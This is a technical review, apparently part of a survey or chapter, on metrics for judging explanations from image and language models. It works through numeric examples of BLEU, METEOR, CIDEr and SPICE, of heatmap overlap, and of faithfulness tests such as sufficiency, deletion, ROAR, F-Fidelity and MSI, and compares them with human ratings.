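Suppose the reference explanation for the happy girl is "because she has a big smile on her face". One system writes "because her team just scored a goal", which is also true. Another writes "because she has a big frown on her face", which is false.

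| | "…her team just scored a goal" | "…she has a big frown on her face" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 3 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| Pairs | 0 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Triples | 0 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Sequences of four | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Length factor | 0.75 | 1 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.60 |

The valid explanation shares only "because", "her" and "a" with the reference. The false one differs from the reference in one word and scores $(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6})^{1/4} \approx 0.60$.

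The exact zero is partly an artifact of BLEU's geometric mean, which is zero whenever one of its parts is zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that this can make BLEU meaningless for a single sentence. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where the counts are added up before the mean is taken. Smoothed versions avoid the zero, but they would still rank the frown far above the goal.

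### What else can count as a match

ROUGE, a family of metrics from summarization, measures how much of the reference the generated sentence covers. ROUGE-n is the share of the reference's n-grams that reappear in the generated sentence. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the sentence about the goal, that series has two words, such as "because" and "a", so the sentence covers 2/9 of the reference. The sentence about the frown covers 8/9.

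METEOR also accepts words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Let $P$ be the share of the generated sentence's words that find a partner and $R$ the share of the reference's words that do. In the original version,

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

A chunk is an unbroken run of matched words in the same order in both sentences. The fraction on the left gives most weight to recall, and the factor on the right penalizes scattered matches. The goal has three matches in three chunks and scores 0.17. The frown has eight matches in two chunks and scores 0.88. METEOR's synonym matching misses some words with similar meanings. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation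 Systems*, point out that WordNet does not list "cheerful" as a direct synonym of "happy", so METEOR treats that pair as a mismatch, just like "sad" and "happy".

CIDEr (consensus-based image description evaluation) gives more weight to unusual n-grams. Each sentence becomes a list of numbers $\mathbf{g}^n$, one for each n-gram. The number is the n-gram's frequency in the sentence times the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain it. An n-gram found in the references for every image gets a weight of $\log 1 = 0$, while one found for 10 images in 1,000 gets $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ times its frequency. The score is the average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, between the sentence $c$ and its $m$ references:

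$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\|\mathbf{g}^n(c)\|\,\|\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\|}$$

CIDEr averages the scores for word sequences of length one to four. The frown example would lose more under CIDEr than under BLEU if "smile" is rare in the references, but the goal example would gain nothing, since the words it shares with the reference are very common. The evaluation server described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which limits the credit for repeated words and penalizes differences in length, because the original was easy to game.

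SPICE (semantic propositional image caption evaluation) compares statements instead of word sequences. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, noticed that a caption about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field can look alike to the older metrics because both contain "standing on top of a". Their metric parses each sentence into objects, attributes and relations, then combines precision and recall over these items:

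$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Parsing the reference sentence about the smile by hand gives six items: she, smile, face, the smile is big, she has the smile, and the smile is on the face. The sentence about the frown also gives six, but only "she" and "face" match, so it scores 0.33. The sentence about the goal has no matches and scores 0. SPICE therefore penalizes the false sentence about the frown appropriately, but still scores it higher than the true sentence about the goal.

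BERTScore matches words by meaning in context. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. Each vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ in the reference $x$ is then paired with the most similar vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ in the generated sentence $\hat{x}$, and vice versa:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

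Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to recognize paraphrases. It combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score a sentence about people who like visiting places abroad higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also observed that BLEU barely penalizes swapping cause and effect in a long sentence with "because", which is a serious weakness in a metric for explanations.

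Words with opposite meanings remain a problem, since they occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. In an example from Saadany and colleagues, a translation with "anger" where the reference had "happiness" got a BERTScore of 0.85. That score is hard to interpret alone because raw scores use only part of the scale, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison of BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore with human ratings of 400 translated tweets is more informative. Three quarters of the translations distorted the sentiment, and the highest correlation between any of the three metrics and the ratings was 0.39. The test was deliberately hard, since the people who wrote the references kept as much of the faulty translations' wording as they could. But a false explanation can easily be this close in wording to a true one.

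### Comparing a heatmap with a human outline

For visual explanations, the reference is a region that people marked. VQA-X includes such outlines, and Rodis and colleagues list another dataset, VQA-HAT, with human attention maps for about 60,000 questions. Four measures are common:

- *Overlap*, or intersection over union, turns the heatmap into a mask by keeping the cells above some threshold. It divides the area that the mask and the human region share by the area that they cover together.
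- The *pointing game* looks only at the heatmap's brightest point. A point inside the human region is a hit, and the score is the share of pictures with a hit.
- *Rank correlation*, which Park and colleagues used for PJ-X's maps, compares the order of the cells by weight.
- *Earth mover's distance*, which they also used, treats each map as a pile of earth with a total weight of one. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other:

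$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the weight moved from cell $i$ of one map to cell $j$ of the other, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the cells. Lower scores are better.

If a person outlines the second and third cells in a strip of five, the human map is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Map A is (0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and map B is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0, 0).

| Measure | Map A | Map B |
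|---|---|---|
| Overlap, keeping cells of at least 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Rank correlation | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Map A does better on the pointing game even though half its weight lies to the right of the outline. Map B is better on overlap and distance, and the rank correlations are almost equal. But the overlap result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, map A scores 0.50 and map B 0.33.

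None of these measures accounts for a decision having more than one valid reason. If the person outlined the girl's mouth and the heatmap marks the ball in the net, the overlap is zero and the result is a miss in the pointing game. With earth mover's distance, the penalty even depends on how far the net is from her face in the photograph.

### Do the text scores agree with people?

Kayser and colleagues used the examples of the smile and the goal to argue that existing metrics are poor at recognizing different correct explanations. They then checked the metrics against human ratings in their benchmark, *e-ViL*. It covers four models (PJ-X, e-UG, FME and RVT), each of which explained its answers on three datasets (VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR). The questions in VCR are about film scenes and often require guessing at people's motives.

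For every combination of model and dataset, the researchers drew 300 items that the model had answered correctly. Three annotators rated each explanation. They first answered the question themselves, and their rating counted only if they got it right. They then said whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes" (1 point), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). They also rated the reference explanation for the same item, without knowing which was which.

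The average is the explanation score $S_E$. With $S_T$ for the model's score on the task itself, usually its accuracy, the overall score is

$$S_O = S_T \cdot S_E$$

On VQA-X, RVT had a task score of 68.6% and an explanation score of 67.1%, which multiply to an overall score of 46.0%. Multiplying the scores prevents a model from ranking first with a few good explanations and many wrong answers, and it can change the ranking. PJ-X scored lower than RVT for explaining its correct answers, at 65.4%, but it answered more questions correctly and had a higher overall score, at 49.9%.

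| Explanation score in percent | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 59.2 |
| FME | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Reference explanations | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

Some of the human explanations used as references are poor. In a separate check, about 17% of the ratings for those in e-SNLI-VE were "no" or "weak no". Many of the dataset's explanations were written to compare two sentences, and the researchers later replaced one sentence with a picture. Before filtering, they judged 36% of these explanations incorrect. When a reference is bad, a better generated explanation can lose points for differing from it.

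The ratings covered 3,566 generated explanations, after the removal of 34 for which all three annotators had answered the question wrongly. *e-ViL* reports how well each metric's ranking of these explanations correlates with the human one:

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
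| SPICE | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.162 | 0.116 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

Across all datasets, no metric's correlation exceeds 0.293. The paper reports no significant correlation on VCR for BLEU, ROUGE or CIDEr, but it uses a strict significance threshold of 0.001. With nearly 1,200 explanations, CIDEr's correlation of 0.093 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, though it is still too weak to be of much use.

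Kayser and colleagues suggest that the metrics do worst on VCR because its explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. The number of references may also matter, since the VQA-X test set has about three per question and e-SNLI-VE has one. Because three ratings per explanation are a noisy standard, even a perfect metric would fall short of 1.

These figures concern individual explanations. Averages over whole systems can agree with people much better, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out. In Banerjee and Lavie's tests, METEOR's correlation with human judgments was 0.964 for whole translation systems but only about 0.33 to 0.35 for single translations. Anderson and colleagues found a system-level correlation of 0.88 for SPICE on image captions, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. A text metric may therefore help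 to rank two captioning systems but be almost useless for judging whether a particular explanation is good. Even the ranking is less reliable for explanations, because one system may consistently give valid reasons that the references leave out.

### Adding more references

If one reference leaves out a detail, another might mention it. *CIDEr* (2014) tested whether more references help when scoring image descriptions, using up to 50 per picture. People saw a reference and chose which of two other sentences was more similar to it, and the researchers measured how often a metric matched their choices. In a pilot study, ROUGE-1 matched people's choices 63% of the time with one reference and 77% with five. On a larger set of photographs, the CIDEr metric reached 84% with 48 references, while people themselves reached about 90%.

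When both sentences were correct human descriptions of the same photograph, though, CIDEr matched human judgments only 71.8% of the time and BLEU-4 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test also measured how similar a description was to what most people wrote, rather than how good it was. If 45 of 48 people mention the girl's smile, a metric that matches their consensus should give a lower score to a description that mentions the goal instead.

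In *CLEVR-X*, Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) examined the number of reference explanations. Their dataset has 3.6 million explanations for about 850,000 questions on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Because a program produced each scene and question, they could trace which objects the correct answer depends on and insert them into sentence templates. They produced up to ten references per question by varying the template, the synonyms and the order of the objects.

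Salewski and colleagues scored the explanations of a PJ-X model with different numbers of reference explanations. BLEU-4 needed nearly three references to reach 95% of its final value, while CIDEr reached 95.7% with one. They suggest that CIDEr settles faster because it gives more weight to important words. A simpler reason is that CIDEr averages over the references, so its expected score is about the same with one randomly chosen reference as with ten. BLEU gives credit for an n-gram found in any reference, so each additional reference can only add matches. CIDEr's faster convergence is therefore not evidence that it judges explanations better.

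The references also vary mainly in wording. "Cube" may become "box", or two objects may change places, but the reason stays the same. The experiment therefore shows how many paraphrases a metric needs, but not how many different reasons. Salewski and colleagues warn that on VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, an automatic metric may misjudge a correct explanation that mentions aspects no reference covers.

They are more confident about CLEVR-X, where they say the metrics capture whether an explanation is factually correct and complete. That seems too optimistic. The average explanation in the dataset has about 21 words. If a model gets only one color wrong, in the middle of an explanation that long, its BLEU-4 is still 0.87. PJ-X scored 0.874. Most of its explanations may well have been correct, but a model that made one such error in every explanation could score about the same.

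### What researchers use now

The older metrics remain standard. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) scores explanations on VQA-X with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) still presents BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE as the metrics for textual explanations. For self-driving cars, *CoC-VLA* (2025) uses BLEU, ROUGE-L, CIDEr, SPICE and a score from a language model judge. The paper describes SPICE as ignoring meaning, although SPICE was designed to compare meaning.

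Automatic metrics remain in use partly because of cost. Even Kayser and colleagues used a combination of them to choose their models' settings, because asking people about every setting would have been too expensive.

Newer comparisons with human judgment give little reason to trust the scores more. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, finds that many studies report no correlation or inconsistent ones. The remaining evidence comes from neighboring tasks:

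- In *Defeasible Visual Entailment* (2024), models write sentences that strengthen or weaken a claim about a picture. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with human ratings.
- *VISCO* (2024) tests critiques of a model's visual reasoning. BLEU's agreement with people, as a rank correlation, was 0.41 on 200 comparisons. A score that used a language model to match explanations with human ones reached 0.58.
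- *Lexara-RF* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions about data with charts and text. The correlations were 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore.

*BenGER* (2026) reports a much better result for solutions to problems in German law. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores correlated at about 0.7 with human grades on 45 solutions. But the graders used the same reference solution as the metrics, so close agreement is to be expected. Likeness scores can work well when the task is to reproduce a particular line of argument, but people who ask only whether an explanation justifies the answer apply a different standard.

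Adding references may also help less than it used to. *References Matter* (2025) found that additional references brought metrics closer to human judgments on summaries from older systems, but not on summaries from large language models, where the correlations were weak or absent. If the same is true of explanations, metrics that could distinguish clumsy sentences from decent ones in 2018 may not distinguish between two fluent ones now.

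### Likeness and the model's own reasons

Even a metric that accounted for every valid human reason would not show which one the model used. The surfing model's explanation about the board could match a human reference word for word, even though the model used only the water.

People can also prefer explanations that draw little on the picture. RVT's text generator received little information about the picture beyond the names of detected objects, yet people on average preferred its explanations to those of PJ-X and FME. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to the language model's ability to write convincingly.

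The usual reply is that likeness was never meant to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for instance, uses BLEU and BERTScore as a sign of how plausible users would find explanations. Human reasons are a sensible standard for a justification, but likeness to one human sentence is not a good measure of whether an explanation meets that standard. A justification should be true and should support the answer. Of the two explanations above, only the one about the goal does both, yet all the word-matching scores rank the one about the frown higher. *Believing without Seeing* instead proposes scores that need no reference and measure whether the details in an explanation fit the picture and rule out other answers.

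A heatmap can score low because it correctly reveals a fault in the model. The map that exposed the fault in the doctor-and-nurse classifier, for example, would match a human outline of the stethoscope poorly. When there are independent reasons to think a heatmap is faithful, a poor match with the human region is evidence about the model rather than a defect in the explanation.

The overall score in *e-ViL* is designed to reward justifications of correct answers. It gives zero to every explanation of a wrong answer, on the simplifying assumption that such an explanation is always false. An engineer debugging the model would value an accurate account of what caused an error more than another good reason for a correct answer.

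## Scoring highlighted evidence by removing or keeping it

If a highlighted region produced a prediction, removing the region should weaken the prediction, and the model should still make it when given only that region. Researchers can test both by running the model on the altered inputs, without a human explanation for comparison.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such scores for rationales in text. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the whole input $x$. Let $f(r)$ be its probability when only the rationale $r$ remains, and $f(x \setminus r)$ its probability when everything except the rationale remains. Then

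$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the model does almost as well with the rationale alone as with the whole input. The name is easy to misread, since a more sufficient rationale gets a lower score. For comprehensiveness, a high score is better, because it means the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed. Both scores can be negative, and a negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the supposed evidence made the model more confident.

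Turning an attribution into a rationale requires choosing how many words to keep. DeYoung and colleagues either keep as many of the highest-scoring words as people highlight on average in the same dataset, or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% and average the results. They also score random attributions for comparison, because the scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. For a classifier of film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency, while random attributions scored 0.058 and 0.330. On e-SNLI, attention weights were slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

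### Deletion and insertion

For heatmaps, Petsiuk and colleagues follow the probability along a whole curve instead of choosing one cut-off. They sort the $d$ pixels from most to least important. Let $x_{-k}$ be the picture after the top $k$ pixels have gone, and $x_{+k}$ an emptied picture after the top $k$ have come back. The two scores are the areas under the curves, or roughly

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{+k})$$

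A good heatmap has a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, better than Grad-CAM's 0.123 and 0.677. RISE had an advantage because it also works by hiding parts of a picture, which resembles the test procedure.

Whether a high or low score is better depends on what the curve plots. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) plots how often the predicted label changes, which reverses the direction, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are better.

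*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Insertion starts from an empty picture, so a spread-out map brings back useful secondary details sooner. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion.

### Two dogs on a lawn

Suppose a picture contains two dogs, A and B, and a lawn, C. The model's score for "dog" is 0.1 when no dog is visible, 0.5 when a dog is visible without the lawn, and 0.9 when a dog and the lawn are both visible. A second visible dog does not change the score. One explanation marks dog A and another marks the lawn.

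| Rationale | Score with only this visible | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with this removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lawn C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Dog A is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the lawn is better by comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because of the second dog, B. When A is removed, B keeps the score at 0.9, whereas nothing can replace the lawn. Without B, removing A would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.1. A's comprehensiveness would then be 0.8, twice that of the lawn, and A would be the better explanation by both measures. The sufficiency scores would stay the same, because B is already hidden when only A or only the lawn is visible.

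Both measurements are correct. Dog A carries more evidence than the lawn, and the model can more easily do without A. But a comprehensiveness of 0 does not show that the model ignored A, since irrelevant and redundant evidence get the same score. An explanation that marks both dogs has a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, so it scores at least as well as each of the others on both measures, but it no longer shows that one dog is enough.

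Deletion and insertion can also rank heatmaps of this picture differently. If a heatmap ranks the regions A, C, B, the score is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 during insertion and 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 during deletion, an average of 0.6 for each. If it ranks them C, A, B, the score is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 during insertion and 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 during deletion, an average of 0.5 for each. Since a higher average is better for insertion and a lower one for deletion, the first ranking is better on insertion and the second on deletion.

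In this example, no ranking is best at every step of deletion, because the most damaging single removal is the lawn but the most damaging pair is the two dogs. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the ranking with the best curve also gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. Redundant evidence can break that condition, as it does here.

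### Infidelity

The scores so far use only the order of the features or a selection of them. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers in an attribution. They change the input at random and compare the change in output that the attribution predicts with the actual one:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

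Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is the random change that the test subtracts from the input. A lower score is better, and zero means that every prediction was right.

The result depends heavily on which changes the test makes. In the two-dog picture, let each region be 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The attribution then predicts a loss equal to the sum of its numbers for the hidden regions. If the test hides one region at a time, the actual losses are 0 for each dog (A and B) and 0.4 for the lawn (C). The attribution (0, 0, 0.4), which gives the lawn all the credit, therefore has an infidelity of zero. If the test hides two regions at a time, the loss is 0.8 for the two dogs and 0.4 for either dog with the lawn. Now the attribution with zero infidelity is (0.4, 0.4, 0), which gives the lawn no credit. Each attribution does badly on the other test, with the first scoring 0.213 when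 two regions are hidden and the second scoring 0.16 when one is.

Yeh and colleagues prove that many known methods are optimal for some choice of changes. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for a certain random choice of subsets. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength of the measure because it brings the methods into one framework, but it also means that the choice of changes partly determines which method scores best.

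*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Pictures unlike the training data

All of these scores depend on how a model responds to inputs with pieces missing, which it may never have seen in training. If the probability falls after half the pixels turn gray, the cause could be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar look of the picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures degraded in the same way reached 63.53%.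 The degraded pictures evidently still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

The choice of fill also matters. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using fills that included noise, single colors, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably from one fill to another.

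They show that this can happen even with a linear model. If pixel $x_i$ has weight $w_i$, replacing it with zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$, so gradient × input and integrated gradients from a black baseline give the best ranking. Adding random noise $\xi$ to the pixel instead changes the score by $w_i \xi$, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking. A black pixel with a large weight therefore doesn't affect the score in the first test, but may rank first in the second.

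Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of insertion's score comes from pictures that are far from anything the network normally processes, while 80% of deletion's score comes from fairly normal pictures. *Making Sense of Dependence* similarly favors deletion because it starts from the real picture.

None of the fills Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept the pictures normal. With most fills, the network still confidently predicted some class when the whole picture was fill. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill for each network, an image that leaves the units in the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off, but the fill differs between models.

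A developer could also improve these scores by exploiting the difference between normal and altered inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a text model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Highlighted fragments and the leftover text look different from each other and from complete texts, so a model can make confident predictions on the fragments and less confident ones on the leftover text, regardless of how it handles complete texts.

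### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets and replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels ranked most important with the average color. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Because the new network was trained on pictures with similar gaps, the gaps themselves should no longer cause errors. Better heatmaps should lead to a larger drop in accuracy.

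The first test used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. It removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made a worthless ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until the first informative feature was removed.

On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than marking pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of a picture, clearly beat chance. The experiments required creating 540 altered datasets and training five new networks on each.

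ROAR retrains the model, so it tests a different model from the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

The two-dog picture shows how misleading the second case can be. A network trained on pictures without lawns may still learn to recognize dogs well. ROAR would then make the lawn look unimportant, although the original model's score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 without it. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence either, because if dog A is removed instead, the new network can learn from dog B.

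Later work also casts doubt on the argument that a fall in accuracy is evidence that the heatmap is good. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of bird photographs without using information about any model, either as scattered random pixels or as a single random rectangle. When half of each picture was removed, the retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy with the scattered pixels removed and only 28.2% with the rectangle removed. By ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation, even though it only destroys more of the picture's content.

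Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet the average ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The average score on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, improved in 78 of 81. ROAR therefore favors maps that form compact blobs, and a better score does not by itself show that a map contains more information about the model.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps

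In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to ROAR, that the removed area can itself reveal the answer. If the heatmaps always mark the dog, the retrained network can learn that a dog-shaped gap means "dog". Accuracy then stays high and a good heatmap gets a bad score.

Their alternative, F-Fidelity, trains one network for all the methods under comparison. They take the original network and train it a little further on inputs with random gaps, which cover at most a share $\beta$ of the input. Since no heatmap determines the gaps, they reveal nothing about the answer. To score an explanation with $s$ highlighted features out of $d$, they remove a random share of the highlighted features,

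$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

and measure how much accuracy falls. Here $\alpha$ is the share that they would remove if there were no limit. Suppose a heatmap highlights 40 of 100 patches, $\alpha$ is one half and $\beta$ is 10%. Without the limit, the test would remove 20 patches. With it, the share drops to a quarter and the test removes 10, so the gaps are no larger than those in training. A bigger fall is better. A second score removes features outside the highlighted part in the same way, and there a smaller fall is better.

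To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to existing heatmaps, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They then compared this ranking with the one each metric produced when highlighted parts were removed. The ideal correlation was −1. On Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, removal without retraining scored 0.81, and ROAR scored 0.99, meaning that it ranked the maps almost exactly backwards. On a second set of photographs, F-Fidelity reached −1. When the test kept the highlighted parts and removed the others, all the metrics ranked the maps correctly in both sets.

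F-Fidelity is clearly an improvement, though it still tests an altered version of the model, as Singh and colleagues point out. Limiting how much is removed makes the test inputs more normal, but redundant evidence can still make an important region look unimportant. If a dog fills a third of the picture and the test may hide only a tenth of the picture, most of the dog stays visible, and so does any second dog.

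### A metric for several valid masks

In 2026, Singh and colleagues designed Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI) for pictures in which two or more regions are each enough for the prediction. Deletion gives a poor score to a mask that covers only one of these regions, even though the mask is valid. They also object that insertion and deletion hardly penalize a mask for covering far more than it needs to.

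MSI splits a heatmap at a threshold $\alpha_{\min}$ into a relevant and an irrelevant part:

$$\text{MSI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\text{Show}(>\!\alpha_{\min}) - \text{Show}(\le\!\alpha_{\min}) + \text{AUC}_{\text{show}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{hide}}\Big) - \text{mask size}$$

The first two terms are the model's accuracy with only the relevant part visible and with only the rest visible. $\text{AUC}_{\text{show}}$ is the average accuracy as the threshold rises from $\alpha_{\min}$ to 1, leaving fewer and fewer of the relevant pixels. For $\text{AUC}_{\text{hide}}$, the test starts with the relevant part alone and removes its pixels in order of importance, most important first. The expression with the factor of one half is the base score. Mask size is the share of the picture at or above the threshold. In practice, MSI lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

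Singh and colleagues show this with two masks for the same picture of a handwritten digit on a cluttered background. The model recognizes the digit from either mask alone.

| | Smaller mask | Larger mask |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Deletion | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| MSI base score | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mask size | 0.247 | 0.887 |
| MSI | 0.617 | −0.019 |

MSI separates the masks clearly, but only because of its size penalty. The base scores are almost the same and slightly better for the larger mask. Preferring small masks is sensible, since a mask that covers 89% of a picture explains little. But nothing in the model's behavior determines how much size should count, so the weight is a choice. Under this formula, marking another 10% of the picture has the same effect on MSI as losing 0.1 of the base score.

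The formula can be applied to the two-dog picture using the "dog" scores from above, because Singh and colleagues allow confidence in place of accuracy. This example assumes that each dog covers 10% of the picture and that every mask keeps or removes each pixel completely.

| Mask | Base score | MSI if the lawn covers 60% | MSI if the lawn covers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
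| Both dogs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog A and lawn | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both dogs and lawn | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The best mask marks only the dogs when the lawn is large and everything when the lawn is small, even though the model's scores are the same in both cases.

Dog A alone gets a base score of 0 because dog B is outside the mask. The same thing happens whenever a second valid region is outside the mask. If the mask and the rest of the picture both give perfect accuracy, the first two terms cancel, and the base score cannot exceed 0.5. A mask therefore scores higher on MSI for covering all the valid regions, and a single valid region does not count as a good explanation in its own right. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that a score near 0 is ambiguous. The mask may be too large, or it may be small and valid while another valid region exists elsewhere.

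MSI scores also depend on the threshold. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI for a given model and dataset, and they used 0.5 for two datasets and 0.4 for a third, so the reported scores are best cases. The threshold also makes MSI depend on the exact values in a heatmap. Squaring every value keeps the pixels in the same order, but it turns 0.6 into 0.36, so that pixel drops out of the mask at a threshold of 0.5. Squaring doesn't change insertion and deletion scores if each step adds or removes a fixed percentage of pixels.

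### Training an explainer on its own test

Singh and colleagues trained their own explainer, the small network on top of a frozen model, on an approximation of the metric. They call it LAX (Learnable Adapter eXplanation), and its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(M)$$

The first term is small when the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ for the masked picture matches the correct label $y$. The second is small when the heatmap $M$ is concentrated in a few places. Because $y$ is the correct label and not the model's own answer, LAX learns to highlight evidence for the correct label even when the model's answer is wrong, which makes it doubtful as a tool for explaining errors.

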